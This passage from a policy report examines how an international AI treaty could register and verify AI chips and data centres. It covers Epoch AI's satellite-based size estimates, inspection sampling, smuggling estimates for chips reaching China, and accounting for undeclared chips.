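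Declared sites might also become targets. Unlike the nuclear and chemical treaties, the draft explicitly allows members to sabotage or bomb a facility as a last resort to stop a superintelligence project, subject to later review by the council. The authors argue that an explicit threat deters violations and lets the treaty set limits on force. A register would add little danger for the largest data centers, whose locations other governments probably already know. It would reveal more about small or military clusters, whose owners have the strongest reasons to keep them off the list.

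### Do existing chips matter?

Registering only new chips would save much of this effort. Chip makers produce more computing power every year, so unregistered chips would be a small share of the total within a few years. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share.

If 1 percent of the world's estimated 20 million H100-equivalents stayed off the register and one owner assembled them, those 200,000 chips could complete a banned training run of 10²⁴ operations in about four hours. If the world's stock tripled and the number of unregistered chips stayed the same, their share would fall to a third of a percent, but the run would still take about four hours.

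The treaty would also slow the arrival of new chips. If the council limited production to replacement and modest growth, registered chips would take much longer to outnumber the existing ones. The objection is stronger against a rule that doesn't limit production.

The short life of AI chips supports the objectors, however. According to the paper, the chips typically last only a few years, so a hidden stock would shrink as they failed, unless its owner could replace them. The case for finding old chips therefore depends on how much a hidden stock matters in the first few years, and on whether the research restrictions keep the remaining chips from becoming more useful.

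Asking owners to declare their chips voluntarily would not solve the problem, because some would refuse and neither the United States nor China would believe that the other had declared everything. The authors estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is more than twice the number of chips in Hall A, and the current owners have strong reason not to report them.

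## Finding data centers that nobody declared

An authority can find the gaps in a register only by comparing it with another source. The European Commission had little more than a voluntary online directory to compare with its energy database. The draft treaty's duty to declare every cluster above 16 H100s would achieve little if nobody could find the owners who failed to declare. Even without the power to question companies, Epoch AI counts the world's large AI data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements.

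### How Epoch AI counts data centers

Epoch AI's researchers have to hear of a site before they can look for it. *Methodology* lists their sources as company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county for newly cleared land. They found likely data center buildings and confirmed them by comparing them with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

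An AI data center, unlike a warehouse or factory, has large cooling units outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators, and a substation nearby. Free low-resolution satellite images show roughly when builders cleared the land and finished the roofs. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better show individual cooling fans. Diesel generators pollute, so a data center normally needs an air permit, and the permit documents list the number and capacity of its generators. Backup generators can often power the whole site, so their total capacity is a rough guide to its peak demand, although this is less true of the largest new sites.

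The researchers then estimate the site's size from its cooling equipment, since almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. They studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, floor area and fans. The calculation is

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak ratio of facility power to IT power.

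The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The researchers assume a peak ratio of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless they have better evidence. They estimate the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs. They usually have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier.

Researchers had unusually good evidence about the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI. Satellite images showed when each building was built, as well as the substations and gas turbines, and a close-up showed rows of cooling units with 24 fans each. The developer, Crusoe, had also published figures for power and chips. Six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. If the highest figure were right, their estimate would be 23 percent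 too low.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI covered 96 data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, or 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other overhead. The table shows the four largest, with H100-equivalents counted at 8-bit precision. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
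| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 kW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 0.83 kW |

New Carlisle has the most power but ranks third in computing capacity. An official whose register lists only megawatts would therefore mistake it for the most capable site.

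### What the count misses

Epoch AI estimates that its list covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The figure was 15 percent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, gives priority to the largest, and acknowledges that it misses many below 100 MW. To calculate its coverage, Epoch AI needed an estimate of all the AI chips sold, because it could not work out how much it was missing by counting buildings.

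The size estimates seem fairly good. At one building of Google's Omaha data center, the cooling model gave 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. But the researchers had tuned the model to the same reference data they used to test it, so the test overstates how accurate it would be on unfamiliar sites. Their further analysis suggests 80 percent of estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Hall A of the example campus, an estimate within that factor would be between 39 and 77 MW, or 31,000 to 60,000 H100s.

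Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, so their model gave an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. An accurate estimate of a site's size would still not show who rents it.

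An authority could adopt Epoch AI's published method, but would need to train its own analysts. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the method does not explain in detail how to read the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells its results to companies.

The example campus might not appear on Epoch AI's list. Hall A, at 60 MW, is in the size range that the researchers often miss. Hall B would not qualify for the list until construction started, but its grid agreement would already put it on the register under Finland's bill.

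### Other checks for an inspector

Governments can use records and powers that Epoch AI lacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews ways to check compliance with an agreement between countries such as the United States and China. Scher and colleagues later proposed combining many of these methods to locate chips under the draft treaty.

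| Check | What it can reveal | Size of site |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment, substations | Mostly above 100 MW, in Epoch AI's experience |
| Heat images | Whether a building runs day and night | No stated minimum |
| Electricity records | Large customers missing from the register | About 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, 6 MW for 5,000 |
| Financial records | Purchases of chips and equipment | Expensive projects |
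| Chip sales records | Chips delivered but not declared | Any, if the records are complete |
| Inspections | Differences between a declaration and the machines | Down to a single chip, at sites inspectors can enter |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites, or the purpose of known ones | Any, if someone with knowledge speaks |

Electricity records are probably the best starting point for a national authority. The authority could ask every utility for a list of customers above a certain load and compare the list with its register. A 6 MW data center is hard to identify in satellite images, but it is a large customer for a utility. Some of the unmatched customers will be factories, which an official can rule out with a letter or a visit. A foreign government usually cannot demand such a list, so it has to rely more on images and intelligence.

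Heat images can help analysts check buildings they have already found. Computers that run constantly keep a data center within a narrow temperature range all day, so the images could show that a building described as unfinished is already operating. They would not show whether its servers were for AI.

Inspectors at a declared site can compare the identifiers of a random sample of chips with the owner's list. If 5 percent of the listed chips are missing, a sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, because

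1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95.

In Hall A, sampling from the list would probably detect a shortfall of about 2,150 chips. If only 1 percent were missing, the inspectors would need to check about 300 chips. Sampling from the list cannot reveal chips that are not on it, so the inspectors would also have to count the machines or compare the site's power draw with what the listed chips should need. If Hall A drew 70 MW at full load instead of 60, the extra 10 MW could be powering about 7,000 undeclared H100s. The power comparison is less reliable where older and newer chips, or AI chips and ordinary servers, share the building. Cameras and monitored gates would help keep the count valid between visits.

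Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well, because both have strong precedent and can be used to test many kinds of claim. They suggest that governments could also track the hundreds to thousands of specialists able to contribute to advanced AI or chip making. Tracking people intrudes on their lives far more than counting machines does, a privacy concern that Scher and Thiergart acknowledge.

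They rate satellite and heat images, financial intelligence, human sources and chip counts as highly feasible within a year, and monitored gates as highly feasible within two. Having chips prove their rough location by how fast they respond to distant servers would take two to four years. "High" feasibility means only that they know of no major technical obstacle. They assume political will comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, and call the ratings quick estimates in which they have low confidence.

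### Should an authority track chips or buildings?

Scher and Thiergart argue that an international authority should concentrate on chips, partly because one training run could be spread over many sites. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use twenty data centers with 5,000 each. Even if this cost 30 percent more, a figure they chose for illustration, a government could afford it. Each site would draw about 6 MW, about the same as 5,500 American homes, and hundreds of existing data centers were already larger than that. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so after three years a site with the same computing power would need only about 1.5 MW.

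This is a strong argument against relying on satellites to catch a government that wants to hide a project. It is weaker for a regulator that can see its own country's utility records, and Scher and Thiergart accept that focusing on data centers may be enough for domestic rules. Google had already trained its Gemini models across several data centers, although these had fast links between them.

Their next premise is that most data centers are not used for AI. They cite a 2024 estimate that other uses accounted for more than 80 percent of data center electricity. Inspectors would have to visit hundreds or thousands of buildings, including some that run classified government networks, to confirm that they contained no AI chips. That share is probably lower now, after two years of heavy building for AI, but ordinary data centers still greatly outnumber AI clusters.

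Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so an authority could list new chips as they leave the production line. The list could then become inaccurate as chips pass through server makers, resellers and cloud companies, which is where chips disappeared in the known smuggling cases.

A list of new chips would also omit the millions already in use, which nobody has tracked centrally. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, chips sold after the list began would make up 60 percent of all the computing power sold to date after one year, and 84 percent after two. The draft treaty's objection to ignoring older chips would still apply.

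Scher and Thiergart also recommend monitoring buildings. A data center without AI chips may have enough power and cooling to add them later, so they suggest that it might have to register too. One possible threshold is 1 MW, which they equate to about 1,000 H100s, though it would be about 700 at the example campus's 1.4 kW per chip. They expect thousands to tens of thousands of data centers to exceed this threshold. They consider a building register and a chip register equally feasible, and think either could be set up within a year. The EU's experience suggests that getting owners to fill in such a register takes longer than creating it.

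On the example campus, Hall B would not appear in a chip register until its chips were on the way, while a building register could include it years earlier. For Hall A, a regulator could check the entries in the two registers against each other, since 43,000 H100s need about 60 MW.

### Registers of chip owners and chip makers

There are two main ways to compile a chip register. Scher and Thiergart describe one in which owners or data center operators report what chips they have and where the chips are, and every sale requires an update with the new owner and location. They also suggest registering the important chip factories and having each company document the transfer and storage of chips and components, which they call a chain of custody.

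*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines a global supply registry with a chain of custody and identity checks on buyers. It adds export controls and limits on chip production so that governments could halt large training runs everywhere. The paper compares the system to income tax, where employers withhold money before paying wages and auditors check the accounts later. Chip sellers would similarly check buyers before delivery, and auditors would later compare the records along the chain.

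The weak points of the two registers are different:

| | Owners report | Makers and sellers report |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already sold | Listed only if the owner comes forward | Traceable to the first buyer, if old sales records survive |
| Resale | Accurate if the buyer and seller both report | Lost at the first sale by someone outside the system |
| Smuggling | Smugglers don't register | Shows who last held the chips legally |
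| Rented computing time | User not listed | User not listed |

An authority with both lists could ask the last legal buyer of a missing chip where it went. With only the owners' list, it would not know the chip existed. Neither list covers customers who rent computing power, so Al Ramiah and colleagues also want identity checks on users. Scher and Thiergart caution that a determined government could defeat ordinary serial numbers, so an international register might need chips with stronger proof of identity.

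### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but perhaps a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips located abroad that Chinese companies rent.

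The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from chips that allegedly left legal supply chains. Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 such chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Prosecutors have yet to prove most of the allegations in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The resulting median is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

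The other calculation multiplies the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, and gives 700,000. The similar results are encouraging, but both calculations rely heavily on press reports and share some cases, so they could have the same gaps.

Online listings provide further evidence. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

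Customs records can reveal missing shipments even when there is no chip register. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Delays and differences in valuation can make two countries' figures disagree, but a sixfold difference deserves an investigation. These figures do not show how many of the servers contained AI chips.

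### Comparing sales with declarations

A gap between the number of chips a company imported and the number found at its sites can be hard to interpret. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's range for the number of chips diverted starts at zero.

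An authority could make the same comparison for a whole country, much as nuclear inspectors calculate material unaccounted for. Suppose that sellers' records show one million H100-equivalents delivered to an invented country, and owners there have declared 700,000 installed chips, also in H100-equivalents. Some of the difference has innocent explanations:

| | Estimate | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
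| Sold into the country | 1,000,000 | ± 50,000 |
| Sold but not yet installed | 200,000 | ± 60,000 |
| Failed or scrapped | 30,000 | ± 20,000 |
| Legally resold abroad | 20,000 | ± 10,000 |
| Expected in declarations | 750,000 | ± 81,000 |
| Declared | 700,000 | None assumed |
| Unaccounted for | 50,000 | ± 81,000 |

The 5 percent error in sales is realistic. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the researchers removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of their world total, because they had not subtracted some of Oracle's chips from another category. That correction was larger than their central estimate of all chips smuggled into China. The figures for failures and legal resale are assumptions.

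Chips awaiting installation are the largest source of uncertainty. When quarterly sales grow 2.5 times a year, the latest quarter accounts for about

1 − 2.5^(−1/4) ≈ 20 percent

of all computing power ever sold. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter between sale and use. If the delay were two months, the share would be 14 percent, and if it were four months, 26 percent. Sales can also jump within a single quarter. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

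If the four errors are independent, the combined error is √(50² + 60² + 20² + 10²) ≈ 81 thousand. The authority therefore cannot tell whether the missing 50,000 are a problem. Even 80,000 undeclared H100s, almost twice the number in Hall A, would be within the margin of error. A single cluster of those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 43 days at the rate assumed for the example campus.

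The margin is larger for countries with more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If that is roughly 14 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, the same percentage errors would leave a margin of more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about the capacity of Colossus 2.

The authority could reduce the uncertainty considerably by requiring owners to declare each chip by serial number on delivery instead of after installation. It could then match each sale to a declaration and wouldn't have to guess how many chips were in warehouses. In the invented country, this would leave only the errors for failed and resold chips, or about 22,000 H100-equivalents. Owners could reduce those errors too by providing proof of destruction and export records, and inspectors could concentrate on the companies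 whose chips were still missing.
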